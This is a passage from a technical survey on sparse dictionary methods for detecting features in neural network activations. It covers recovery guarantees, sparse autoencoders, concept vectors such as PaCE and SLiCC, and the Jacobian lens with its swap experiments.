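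The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *An Open Problem on Sparse Representations in Unions of Bases*, credit the concept to Donoho and Elad. Every k-sparse code is unique if and only if the spark is greater than 2k. The example dictionary has a spark of 3, so one active feature can always be identified, but two may not be.

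The spark can't exceed d + 1, and random directions almost always reach that maximum. With d = 4,096, the condition would allow 2,048 active features. This number is much too optimistic in practice, because it assumes that the activation contains no noise and that someone can find the code. Computing the spark of a given dictionary is also NP-hard, as *New results on sparse representations in unions of orthonormal bases* (2024) notes.

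### Coherence

Coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute inner product between any two different components, after scaling all components to length one. If μ is the coherence, then

spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ

according to *Conditions for Unique Reconstruction of Sparse Signals Using Compressive Sensing Methods* (2017). It follows that k-sparse codes are unique whenever k is less than half of 1 + 1/μ. In the example μ is 0.8, so the spark is at least 2.25, and since it is a whole number it must be at least 3.

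The guarantee is conservative even for the best possible dictionary. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives a lower limit on coherence, the Welch bound, which is about 1/√d for a large dictionary. For d = 4,096, this limit is about 1/64, so the guarantee covers at most 32 active features.

The guarantee also depends entirely on the pair of components whose inner product is largest in absolute value. The near-duplicates "pathogen" and "pathogens" from the earlier example, whose inner product is 0.95, would reduce it to one active feature, however well separated the other components are. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) plots the inner products between components of SAEs trained on vision models and finds a sharp peak at zero for ordinary SAEs. That peak describes typical pairs, and a few near-duplicates would hardly show in such a plot. *Toward Identifiable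 Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that SAE dictionaries often contain both a component and a near copy of its opposite, which would put the coherence close to 1.

### The restricted isometry property

Noise requires a stronger condition than uniqueness. Replacing one unit of "pathogen" with one unit of "pathogens" moves the activation by only 0.32, compared with 1.41 for two orthogonal components. A small disturbance could therefore turn one code into the other. The restricted isometry property excludes such cases by requiring that

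(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most a given number of non-zero coefficients, where δ is a small constant. In other words, any small set of components must be nearly orthogonal. If the property holds for codes with 2k non-zero coefficients and δ is below 1, different k-sparse codes always give clearly different activations. Candès proved in 2008 that with δ below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, an L1 method recovers the code with an error in proportion to the noise. The "pathogen" pair alone forces δ up to 0.95.

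Nobody can check this property directly for a large dictionary. With 4,096 components and k = 64, there are more than 10¹⁴¹ sets of components to test. Nelson and colleagues test only the combinations that occur in an SAE's own codes, taking the supports of two inputs at a time. They prove that this weaker condition makes the codes nearly unique on the same distribution of inputs, and report that dictionaries learned in practice approximately satisfy it. The restriction to one distribution matters for a detector because an unusual input may activate a combination that nobody tested.

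There is also a proof that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well with different active components.

### How many dimensions a joint fit needs

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover sparse signals from fewer measurements than unknowns. In its best-known result, from 2006, Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho showed that there are dictionaries with d equal to some constant times k log(m/k) for which basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code exactly. Basis pursuit is the limit of the lasso as its penalty approaches zero.

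The number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features, and only logarithmically with the size of the dictionary. However, basis pursuit optimises over all the coefficients, while a later layer of the network or a linear probe takes inner products.

### Linear reading needs more

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how much more. They separate linear representation from linear accessibility, which earlier work often treated as equivalent. They assume h = Dz, and count a feature as linearly accessible if it has a fixed reading vector b_j whose inner product with h is within a tolerance ε of z_j. They require this for every feature and for every k-sparse code with coefficients between −1 and 1. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, similarly distinguish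 linear superposition, where a linear decoder can recover the feature, from non-linear superposition.

Garg and colleagues prove that linear accessibility requires d to be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that order k² log m is enough. The table shows both expressions for a million features, using natural logarithms.

| Active features, k | Joint fit: k log(m/k) | Linear reading, lower bound | Linear reading, upper bound |
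|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,400 |
| 25 | 265 | 2,060 | 8,600 |
| 100 | 920 | 20,000 | 138,000 |

These figures are scalings without their constants, not measured requirements, so they don't imply that an activation with 4,096 numbers can hold 25 active features but not 100. The table does show that the gap between the methods widens as more features become active.

The proof of the upper bound uses each component as its own reading vector. If every pair of components has an inner product below ε/k, then k active features can add at most ε to any reading. Random vectors with entries of ±1/√d have this property when d is large enough. The inner product of two such vectors is an average of d random signs, so the chance that it exceeds μ is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so setting μ = ε/k shows that a d of order k² log m is enough.

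The constants in this proof are large. For a million features with k = 100, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance that the random draw fails, it requires about 2.6 million dimensions, more than the one million needed to give every feature its own dimension. The result still matters for very large dictionaries, because with k and ε fixed, doubling d squares the number of features that the construction can hold.

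For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues consider the table of all responses b_iᵀd_j, with a row for each reading vector and a column for each component. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since a feature that is active alone has to produce the right reading. Each row must also have fewer than 2k other entries larger than ε/k in size. If a row had 2k such entries, at least k of them would share a sign, and an input with exactly k of those same-sign features would push the reading of an absent feature beyond ε.

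If d is too small, some row must have 2k large entries. The table has rank at most d, and a 2003 theorem by Alon shows that a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal has at least one large entry off the diagonal. One large entry is not enough for a contradiction, so the proof applies the theorem separately to every group of m/(4k + 1) features, which shows that each group contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about how many links a network of points must have, then shows that there are enough interfering pairs to give some row 2k large entries.

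The lower bound applies to all m features together, so it can't show that a linear detector would fail on a particular feature. A network could reserve a dimension for one important feature, making it perfectly readable regardless of how well the others can be read.

### A component and its best reading vector can differ

Overlap between components is not enough to prove the lower bound, because overlapping components do not always interfere. In the earlier example, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) overlap, but without d₂, the reading vectors b₁ = (1, −0.75) and b₃ = (0, 1.25) recover both coefficients exactly. Each reading vector is orthogonal to the other feature's component, although neither points along its own feature's component.

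Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case from nearly orthogonal vectors c_j and two further vectors, a and b, that are nearly orthogonal to those and to each other. The component of feature j is c_j + λa, and its reading vector is c_j + λb. With λ = 3, any two components have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while the similarity between a component and its own reading vector is only about 0.1. The readings still work because the inner product of one feature's reading vector with another's component is close to that of the original c vectors. High coherence alone therefore doesn't show that linear reading must fail, even though the coherence guarantee would cover just one active feature here.

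This arrangement requires long vectors, and long reading vectors amplify noise. Garg and colleagues prove that if all components and reading vectors have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each feature's component and reading vector must nearly coincide, and different components must be nearly orthogonal.

In an SAE, the encoder row and decoder column for the same latent often point in different directions. The result helps settle which of them is the feature's true direction. The decoder column describes what the feature adds to the activation and the encoder row is used to measure the feature, so neither has to be its one true direction.

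### Yes-or-no detectors face the same bound

A detector usually has to report only whether a feature is present, not its amount. Garg and colleagues therefore consider features that are either 0 or 1, and require only that each reading exceed a threshold exactly when its feature is present. For k below √m, the lower bound has the same order as before. Adding a constant to each reading and then applying an increasing function such as ReLU doesn't change the bound. It therefore covers the encoder of a ReLU SAE, but doesn't directly cover a top-k encoder, whose cutoff changes with the input.

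*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share a single dimension. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. For example, if the activation is h = z₁ − z₂, with neither coefficient negative, then ReLU(h) gives z₁ and ReLU(−h) gives z₂ as long as the two features are not active together. If both are active by the same amount, h is zero and both readings are wrong.

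Shi and colleagues measure the average error, while Garg and colleagues require a correct answer on every permitted input. A rare combination of features contributes little to the average error, so the average could be misleading for someone trying to detect such a combination.

### Typical inputs are much easier

In the worst case, many features push a reading in the same direction, but this rarely happens if the components are random. Suppose 25 features are active, each with a coefficient of 1, and their components are random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The inner product of two such vectors has a typical size of 1/√4,096, or 1/64. If all 25 contributions to the reading had that size and the same sign, they would add up to 0.39. Because their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total has a typical size of √25/√4,096, or about 0.08.

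This estimate is based on the average squared inner product between components, which *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses as its measure of coherence. A single pair of near-duplicate components barely changes this average.

If the interference is roughly normally distributed, a threshold of 0.5 in this example would produce false alarms on fewer than one input in ten thousand, even with a million absent features. With 100 active features, the typical interference doubles to 0.16, and about 0.07% of absent features exceed the threshold. That rate may be acceptable when checking for one named feature, but across a million features it would produce nearly 700 false alarms per input.

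Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this reasoning into a theorem. The components are random unit vectors, the coefficients are at most 1 in size and don't depend on the components, and the set of active features is fixed in advance. Without noise, every reading is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − p if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/p)

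so d only has to grow in proportion to k, as in compressed sensing. This formula includes its constants. For a million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, it gives about 3,800 dimensions for k = 25 and 15,300 for k = 100. The worst-case construction needed 2.6 million for k = 100 at the same settings.

Noise uses up part of the tolerance, and the amount of noise that Vompa's theorem permits in each coordinate shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log m). In simulations with random dictionaries, failure rates agreed with the predictions where failures were rare. The simulations can't show that language models meet the assumptions, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

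The guarantee applies to one set of active features at a time, chosen without regard to their directions. A real network has one dictionary, and some combinations in it will fail. Training may affect which ones. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions because they occur together. The overlap strengthens both readings in ordinary text but introduces error when a text is about Christmas in July.

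### Is there only one dictionary to find?

Everything so far takes the dictionary as given. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, examine what would follow if language models built their representations from a fixed set of features, which they call atoms. They assume that every representation is exactly a sum of at most K of the M atoms, with non-negative coefficients. They also assume the lower half of the restricted isometry property for codes with up to 2K non-zero coefficients.

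If the inputs are varied enough to include every combination of K atoms in many different proportions, the dictionary is essentially unique. No other dictionary that fits every representation exactly can use fewer than K components per input, and one with fewer than M components in total must use at least 2K on some inputs. For example, a vocabulary might have a single word for a tree beside a sidewalk. The word saves space, but describing a tree on its own then takes that word and another meaning "no sidewalk".

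An SAE has a limited number of components and reconstructs activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained SAE with the correct sparsity still recovers the most common atoms. If the SAE has m components, the guarantee covers any atom that is more frequent, by a constant factor, than all the atoms outside the m most common combined. This guarantee is weak, because under a typical power law it covers a shrinking fraction of the components as the SAE grows. This suggests that detecting a rare feature may require a much larger dictionary, or training data in which the feature is more common.

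The theory predicts that large SAEs keep many of the features found by small ones, that SAEs trained on different texts share features, and that large enough SAEs contain both broad features and their subtypes. Many researchers expect otherwise, because they have seen broad features break up into narrower ones as SAEs grow. Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using 90 million texts and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 components.

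About 70% of the components in the SAEs of size 4,096 had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their components. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15% and typically about 1%. In tests with labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, average detection for each level was best at one of the two largest sizes.

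As predicted, a single component detected the feature for words beginning with "a" well in small SAEs, worse in medium ones, and well again in the largest. Peng and colleagues suggest that a medium SAE uses fewer coefficients by merging the general feature with each subtype, such as "ab" or "ap", so no single component covers all the subtypes.

These results count against the view that SAE features are merely artifacts of size and training data. They are weaker evidence that atoms exist exactly as the theory defines them. An equal mixture of two orthogonal components has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so a match at 0.7 could still be a mixture. The tests also used embeddings of whole texts rather than the internal activations of language models, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next step.

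### Where real activations may break the assumptions

All the guarantees depend on k, and nobody knows its value for a real activation. It probably varies between positions in a text. In the theorems, a feature with a tiny coefficient also counts as much as a strong one. Peng and colleagues used between 32 and 128 active components, depending on the size of the SAE. When they gave the smaller SAEs the same number as the largest, the temporary loss of the "a" feature no longer occurred. The loss may therefore have come from setting k too low rather than from a property of the features.

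Real components may also overlap much more than random ones, especially if they represent related concepts, which tend to be active together. But the overlap in a learned dictionary may exceed the overlap in the model. Among the components that Peng and colleagues selected for prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in an SAE of size 32,768 to 0.008 in one of size 131,072. The larger SAE also used twice as many active components, so its size may not be the only reason for the drop.

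The residual acts as noise and can be far larger than the features. In Wang and Reid's measurements, the fifty components made up only 4.3% of the activation's variance. If the 25 features in the random example made up the same share and the rest were random noise, the typical error in a reading would rise from 0.08 to about 0.38, and roughly one absent feature in eleven would exceed a threshold of 0.5. A structured residual could be worse for a particular detector, because a feature missing from the dictionary can overlap with the monitored component every time that feature occurs.

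## How is a dictionary of named concepts built?

The results on recovery don't depend on what the dictionary's columns mean, but a detector needs a column that represents its feature. The most direct way to get one is to start with a named concept and find a vector for it. The analyst can compute the vector from labelled examples of the concept, take it from a text encoder, or derive it from the network's vocabulary. These methods can give very different vectors for the same concept.

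### One vector from labelled examples

The simplest component is a difference of means. The analyst averages the activations on inputs that have the concept and subtracts the average on inputs that lack it. The subtraction cancels anything equally common in both groups.

Researchers call a vector that points from the activations without a concept to those with it a concept activation vector, or CAV. They usually take it from the weights of a linear probe. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, point out that such weights tend to pick up noise and unrelated features. They use a version that predicts the activation from the label instead of the label from the activation. With a label t of +1 or −1, it minimises

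Σ ‖h − tw − b‖², summed over the examples

and the best w is half the difference of means.

The probe's weights correspond to the reading vector of the previous section, and the difference of means corresponds to the component. In that section's example, the two features have components (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If they occur independently, a probe for the first feature learns weights close to its reading vector, (1, −0.75), while the difference of means gives its component, (1, 0). A dictionary needs the component, because the joint fit already removes the interference between features.

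### Why correlated concepts get overlapping vectors

The difference of means is correct only if the two groups differ only in the concept. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, neckties and beards often occur together because both are common in pictures of men. Erogullari and colleagues found similar CAVs for attributes that occur together, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and opposed CAVs for attributes that rarely do, such as moustaches and makeup.

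The overlap can arise even if the network encodes the concepts separately. Suppose it adds a unit vector u for a necktie and a unit vector v for a beard, and the two are orthogonal. Half the people in the photographs have a necktie and half have a beard. Three quarters of those with a necktie also have a beard, compared with one quarter of those without. The difference of means for neckties is then

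u + (3/4 − 1/4)v = u + 0.5v

and the one for beards is 0.5u + v. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, although the true directions have a similarity of zero. A beard alone produces half the necktie reading that a necktie does, and more photographs with the same mixture would not change this.

Fitting the components jointly can limit the errors that biased components cause. If we decompose the activation v, which represents a beard without a necktie, over the two biased components and require non-negative coefficients, the necktie coefficient is 0 and the beard coefficient is 0.8.

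Correcting the components themselves is better. If the analyst has labels for both concepts, regressing the activations on both labels at once recovers u and v exactly in this example. The labels supply z, and the regression solves for D. A supervised dictionary like this suits a narrow task where someone can list all the relevant variables. A variable missing from the list can still distort the components of any listed variable that it correlates with.

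Erogullari and colleagues take a different approach and penalise the overlap. If C is the matrix whose rows are the CAVs, scaled to length one, they add the penalty

α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

to the original objective. The entries of CCᵀ are the cosine similarities between concepts, so the penalty is zero only when all the vectors are orthogonal. The number α sets how much this matters relative to fitting the examples. If it is too large, the method returns orthogonal vectors that no longer represent the concepts.

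On CelebA, vectors for two image classifiers became almost orthogonal within 300 passes through the data. The average AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept gets a higher reading than a random one without it, fell only slightly. The reading for "pale skin" improved, while the one for "young" got worse.

A second experiment tested whether the new vectors isolate a concept. The researchers stamped a date on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn to associate the stamp with blond hair. They also added a white box to half the stamped photographs and a tenth of the rest. Subtracting the ordinary stamp vector from the activations made the network only slightly more accurate on stamped photographs and much less accurate on clean ones. The network performed well on both when the researchers subtracted the orthogonalised vector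 instead.

The penalty assumes that the true directions are orthogonal. It would recover u and v in the necktie example because they are orthogonal. But if a network encodes beards and moustaches with overlapping directions, the penalty still forces the learned directions apart. A space of d dimensions holds at most d orthogonal vectors, so no overcomplete dictionary can satisfy the penalty.

### PaCE: forty thousand concepts

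*PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) extended the one-vector-per-concept approach to most of the common English vocabulary. It was designed to remove unwanted content from a language model's activations as the model generates text, but it must first estimate how much of each concept is present. The method has five steps.

1. Take the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English texts. For each word, GPT-4 writes about thirty short scenarios that describe the concept, with the help of passages from Wikipedia. This gives more than 1.2 million sentences.
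2. Put each scenario into a prompt that asks the model under study to consider the concept, and record the activation at the last token. Subtract activations recorded for other concepts and scale the differences to length one. The direction along which these differences vary most (their first principal component) becomes the concept's component. Each layer gets its own dictionary.
3. For a given task, ask GPT-4 which concepts are undesirable. When the task is to avoid toxic replies, "harmful" is undesirable, while "bird" and "laptop" are benign.
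4. Decompose the activation over the dictionary.
5. Set the coefficients of the 50 most undesirable concepts to zero, and add the remaining components and the residual back together.

The fourth step uses the elastic net, which minimises

½‖h − Dz‖² + α(τ Σ|z_j| + ½(1 − τ) Σz_j²)

This is the lasso with a second penalty on squared coefficients, which makes similar components share the weight instead of one component getting all of it. The experiments used τ = 0.95 and the 10,000 most frequent concepts. For Llama-2-13B, the larger of the two models, that is about twice as many components as dimensions. Step five keeps the residual because it may contain information, such as grammar, that the dictionary does not cover.

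The paper illustrates the decomposition with an activation that means "red apple". In the numbers from earlier sections, red is (1, 0), apple is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2.6, 0.8), which is two units of red plus one of apple. One older way to remove red is to delete everything in its direction, which leaves (0, 0.8) and also removes the part of apple that overlaps with red. Another is to subtract a fixed multiple of red. Two units would be right for this activation, but other activations contain different amounts. The decomposition first finds the coefficients, here 2 and 1, so we can subtract two units of red and leave apple unchanged at (0.6, 0.8).

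This works only because "apple" is in the dictionary. Luo and colleagues prove that their method reduces to the first of the older methods if the dictionary contains only the undesirable concepts and the penalty is removed. The 9,950 benign concepts are therefore included to account for their share of the activation, as the free columns did for background noise in sound detection.

The tests support the large dictionary, although other parts of the method contributed more. On Llama-2-7B, the average safety score of replies to malicious prompts was 50.2% when the dictionary held a few emotions and the method removed "disgust". The score was 57.6% when the dictionary held 10,000 concepts and the method removed "harmful", 65.1% when GPT-4 chose ten concepts to remove, and 76.5% when it chose fifty. The editing also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 43.4% to 37.1% in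 this model and by less than a point in the 13B model.

The claim that sparsity matters has less support. In a comparison of penalties, the mixed penalty scored 72.0%, the squared penalty alone 68.9% and the lasso penalty alone 66.5%. The squared penalty did better than the lasso even though it sets almost no coefficients to zero. The scores are also only indirect evidence that the coefficients were correct, because they measure what the model wrote after the edit. Incorrect coefficients may still be good enough for removing a group of fifty related concepts.

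The prompt in the second step contains the concept's name, so the vector may partly represent the mention of that word rather than its meaning. Luo and colleagues argue that a sparse fit would represent "killing time" with "spend" and "time" and give little weight to "kill", but they do not report a test of this. They also acknowledge that one vector may not be enough for a concept with several meanings.

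### Word embeddings as components for images

Some networks can produce a vector for any name without examples of the concept. CLIP, for example, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors in a shared space. SpLiCE (Bhalla et al., 2024) uses the text vectors of single words as a fixed dictionary and decomposes each image vector over it with sparse coding. The resulting code is a short list of words that describes the picture.

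Image and text vectors occupy different regions of the shared space, so a linear classifier can tell them apart. Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026) argue in *SCoCCA* that this gap limits how well word vectors can reconstruct an image vector. Subtracting each set's average from its vectors reduces the gap, but the two sets still have different shapes.

Their alternative starts from pairs of images and texts. Canonical correlation analysis finds directions in the two spaces whose readings correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs, while the readings within each space stay uncorrelated with each other. If U holds these reading vectors for images, the dictionary is Σ_X U, where Σ_X is the covariance matrix of the image vectors. Multiplying by the covariance turns reading vectors into components, so that each reading vector has an inner product of 1 with its own component and 0 with all the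 others. The components lie in the image space but no longer have names. To name them, Gordon and colleagues average the image vectors of each labelled class and find the one-to-one matching of components to classes with the greatest total similarity. They then estimate the coefficients with the lasso.

### Several components for each concept

A single component can represent only how much of a concept is present, so a component for "animal" cannot distinguish a dog from a horse. In *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, Li, Phan and colleagues (2025) give each concept a group of 5 to 20 components with non-negative coefficients. The non-negative combinations of a group form a cone, and the mixture of components can represent the kind of animal. The sound detectors represented a cough with several spectra for a similar reason.

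The method learns all the groups together from images labelled with the concepts they contain. It minimises the reconstruction error under the rule that a group's coefficients must be zero whenever its concept is absent from the image. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

- With the components fixed, it finds each image's coefficients by non-negative least squares, using only the groups that the labels allow.
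- It then updates the components one at a time. For each, it takes the images that use it, subtracts the contributions of all other components, and finds the single direction that best fits what remains. That direction can point either way, so the algorithm chooses the sign that preserves more of the positive coefficients and sets the negative ones to zero.

Li and colleagues also train a one-pass encoder that estimates the coefficients directly.

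They tested the groups by image retrieval. The system was given a photograph and one of its concepts, and had to find other photographs with the same concept or the same finer category, such as "dog", which it had never received as a label. The score is the mean average precision of the first twenty results. The table shows this score for one version of CLIP on MS COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes.

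| Method | Same concept | Same finer category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image vector | 0.794 | 0.694 |
| SpLiCE, words grouped by concept | 0.681 | 0.564 |
| Groups learned separately | 0.849 | 0.294 |
| Groups learned together | 0.950 | 0.785 |
| Groups learned together, with encoder | 0.975 | 0.810 |
| The same, with negative coefficients allowed | 0.936 | 0.664 |

The method in the third row has the problem of the necktie and the beard, because it builds each group only from the images that contain its concept and doesn't account for what else is in them. The joint method did far better, particularly on the finer categories. The last row suggests that the non-negativity constraint helps separate concepts. SpLiCE's low score may be partly due to the test, because SpLiCE has no groups and Li and colleagues had to assign each word to the concept with the most similar text vector.

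These scores do not show how well the cones detect a concept, because the query was already known to contain it and the system only had to extract the relevant part. The system fitted only that concept's group to the whole vector, which often worked better than fitting all the groups jointly. Li and colleagues suggest that the single fit retains information shared with other concepts, which helps to find similar pictures. That shared information would interfere with detection.

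### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from July 2026, builds a named dictionary for a language model without labelled examples. The names are the tokens in the model's vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words. Each token's component is the direction in activation space that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* constructs it from derivatives. Suppose we change the activation h at layer ℓ and position t very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activation at that position and at every later position t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that gives this effect to a first approximation. The lens averages it:

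J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers all starting positions, all later positions and a thousand prompts that resemble the model's training text. The result is one d × d matrix for each layer.

The model itself turns a final activation into a score for each token by means of the unembedding matrix, which has one row, u_w, for each token w. Combining the two steps gives the component

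d_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w

and the inner product of d_w with h is the token's score, up to a scaling that all tokens share.

The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from the use of an activation in one context. For example, a change in some direction may raise the score of "spider" by 0.9 in one prompt and lower it by 0.9 in another. These effects cancel, so the direction contributes nothing to the component for "spider". The lens therefore can't represent a direction with strong effects that depend on context.

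An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to intermediate activations, as if J_ℓ were the identity. It agrees closely with the Jacobian lens in the last layers. The Jacobian lens also gives interpretable readings in earlier layers, but its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

### Two readings of the same dictionary

The lens dictionary is overcomplete because it has more tokens than dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues check for a single concept with the thresholded inner product described earlier. To list all the concepts in an activation, they use gradient pursuit to find a sparse non-negative code, usually with at most 25 components.

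The researchers set the limit of 25 by adding components one at a time and comparing the improvement in fit with that from an equally large set of random directions. In the middle layers, the lens components stopped doing better than the random directions after about 25 in the median case. At that point, they explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the random directions explained.

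This dictionary therefore leaves most of the activation unexplained, and it also explains little of other vectors for the same concepts. Gurnee and colleagues also computed a vector for each concept in the older way, by taking the activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The best combination of 16 lens components explained a median of 6–7% of such a vector. If that combination is close to optimal, the cosine similarity between a typical concept vector and its own lens component is at most about 0.25. Two analysts who each add a component called "lightning" to a dictionary could thus have nearly orthogonal vectors. One would mainly detect what accompanies a discussion of lightning, and the other would mainly detect how likely the model is to output the word.

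### The swap experiment

A lens component is a reading vector because it measures how an activation affects the output. Using it as a component in a sum requires further justification, which the researchers looked for by editing activations. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and to name it in one word. Before it answered, they replaced the component for its chosen item with the component for another item outside its ten most likely answers. Replacing "soccer" with "rugby" made the model answer "rugby".

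They then repeated the exchange with the two parts of the concept vectors and scaled all the edits to the same size. The table gives the share of trials in which the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs.

| What was exchanged | Success |
|---|---|
| Lens components | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector made of 16 lens components | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% |

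When the researchers held the relevant lens coefficients at their original values in later layers, even the 5% disappeared. This suggests that the rest of the concept vector had an effect only because later layers converted some of it into lens components.

The contrast is striking, but two aspects of the design favour the lens. First, the test measures which word the model outputs, and the lens's components are defined by their effect on that output. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some relationship was to be expected. Second, the experiment scales both parts to the same size. The lens part has only 6–7% of the variance, so it is normally about a quarter as long as the rest, and equalising the sizes enlarges it nearly fourfold relative to the rest. The experiment therefore measures the effect each part can have per unit of length, not its effect in an unedited activation.

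A harder test used concepts that the model needs for its answer but does not output. For example, completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the intermediate concept "spider". Swapping the component for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. It also took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers' components did, which is evidence against the "spider" component simply containing some of the "8" component.

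The part outside the lens had more effect in this setting. The researchers built vectors for the unspoken concepts from other prompts that implied them, and 25 lens components explained about 10–15% of each vector. Over 90 prompts, swapping the lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, but in only 6% when the lens coefficients were held fixed. The components evidently play a causal role in reasoning as well as in speech, and this is the best evidence that their names are accurate.

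### What the lens misses

A low lens reading does not show that the model lacks the information, because the lens can miss information that the model uses but isn't ready to state. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet numbers appeared among the top lens tokens only when the researchers asked how long the lines were. Similarly, "past" was absent while the model continued a story in the correct tense, but appeared when the model had to say when the events took place.

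Weak readings may also reflect faults in the components. Attempts to exchange number words often failed, and the lens readings for those words were already weak before the exchange. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model calculates with small numbers elsewhere or represents them in directions other than the lens components. They also leave open whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read it. In August 2026, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda published a variant called the R-lens, which is meant to read early layers more faithfully. Its readings there are stronger, which suggests that the original lens is at least partly responsible for the weak readings in those layers.

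Wang and Reid's results, described earlier, also give reason to criticize how people read the lens, because which concepts appear in a reading depends on the selection method and the threshold.

### Concepts longer than one token

The vocabulary has no entry for "black hole", so the lens can show only "black" and "hole". Adding or averaging the two components doesn't solve this, since "hole black" would get the same vector. The original work extends the lens in two ways, by building vectors for a fixed list of concepts and by training additional models to describe activations in phrases.

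Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, propose the Concept Lens, a method that requires less computation. It first takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens and has the model complete each into a phrase that fits the text. To build a vector for each phrase, it gives the model a prompt with an instruction to remember the concept, followed by an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." It collects the activations over that sentence, subtracts the usual activation at each position, and takes a weighted average. Only the concept varies between prompts, so differences in the average should come from the concept. The method then converts the vector for use at other layers and scores the concept by how closely the vector's direction matches that of the activation under study.

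Gong and colleagues tested these vectors against a known answer by splitting 500 single-token words in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". Across five models, the vector built from the pieces was closest to the lens component of the original word in 98.0–99.8% of cases. Using only the first piece or averaging both succeeded in at most 66.8% of cases.

The main test used 2,400 incomplete sentences per model, and each sentence implied a multi-token concept without naming it. The method succeeded on a sentence if the concept ranked among the top ten entries at any middle layer.

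| Method | Concept found by the method itself | Concept supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with the R-lens | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Fixed list of 38,400 concepts | 21.7% | 74.0% |

The figures are averages over the five models. The second column matters for detecting a known feature, because the analyst already has the name and doesn't need to get it from the model. The two lenses perform almost equally in that column, so the R-lens's advantage in the first column comes mostly from producing better candidates. But these are hit rates, and a detector also needs a low false-alarm rate. Counting a success at any of many layers makes both hits and false alarms more likely.

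Swapping the vectors of two concepts moved the matching answer into the model's top ten in 28–61% of trials, compared with 2–5% for random directions. Gong and colleagues also note that a sentence can imply a concept that the model doesn't represent while completing the sentence. Some apparent misses may therefore be correct readings.

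## How is a known feature found in a dictionary learned without labels?

The dictionaries in the previous section start from names, and the Jacobian lens, the largest of them, leaves most of the activation unexplained. The alternative is to learn whatever components best reconstruct a large set of unlabelled activations, and then look for the wanted feature among them. These components fit the activations better, but the feature may have no component of its own, or may have one that detects it only some of the time.

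### Training a sparse autoencoder

To train an SAE, researchers run a model on a large body of text, record the activations at one layer, and adjust the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise the average of

‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ|z_j|

where z is the output of the encoder. This is the lasso objective, except that training chooses D and the encoder's weights for all the activations at once.

If every component doubles in length and every coefficient halves, the reconstruction stays the same but the penalty falls by half. The standard training recipe prevents this by fixing the length of every component at one.

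Top-k SAEs need no sparsity penalty, but some of their latents can stop firing, meaning that their coefficients are no longer above zero on any input. An extra term in the objective revives these dead latents by using them to reconstruct the part of the activation that the other latents fail to reconstruct.

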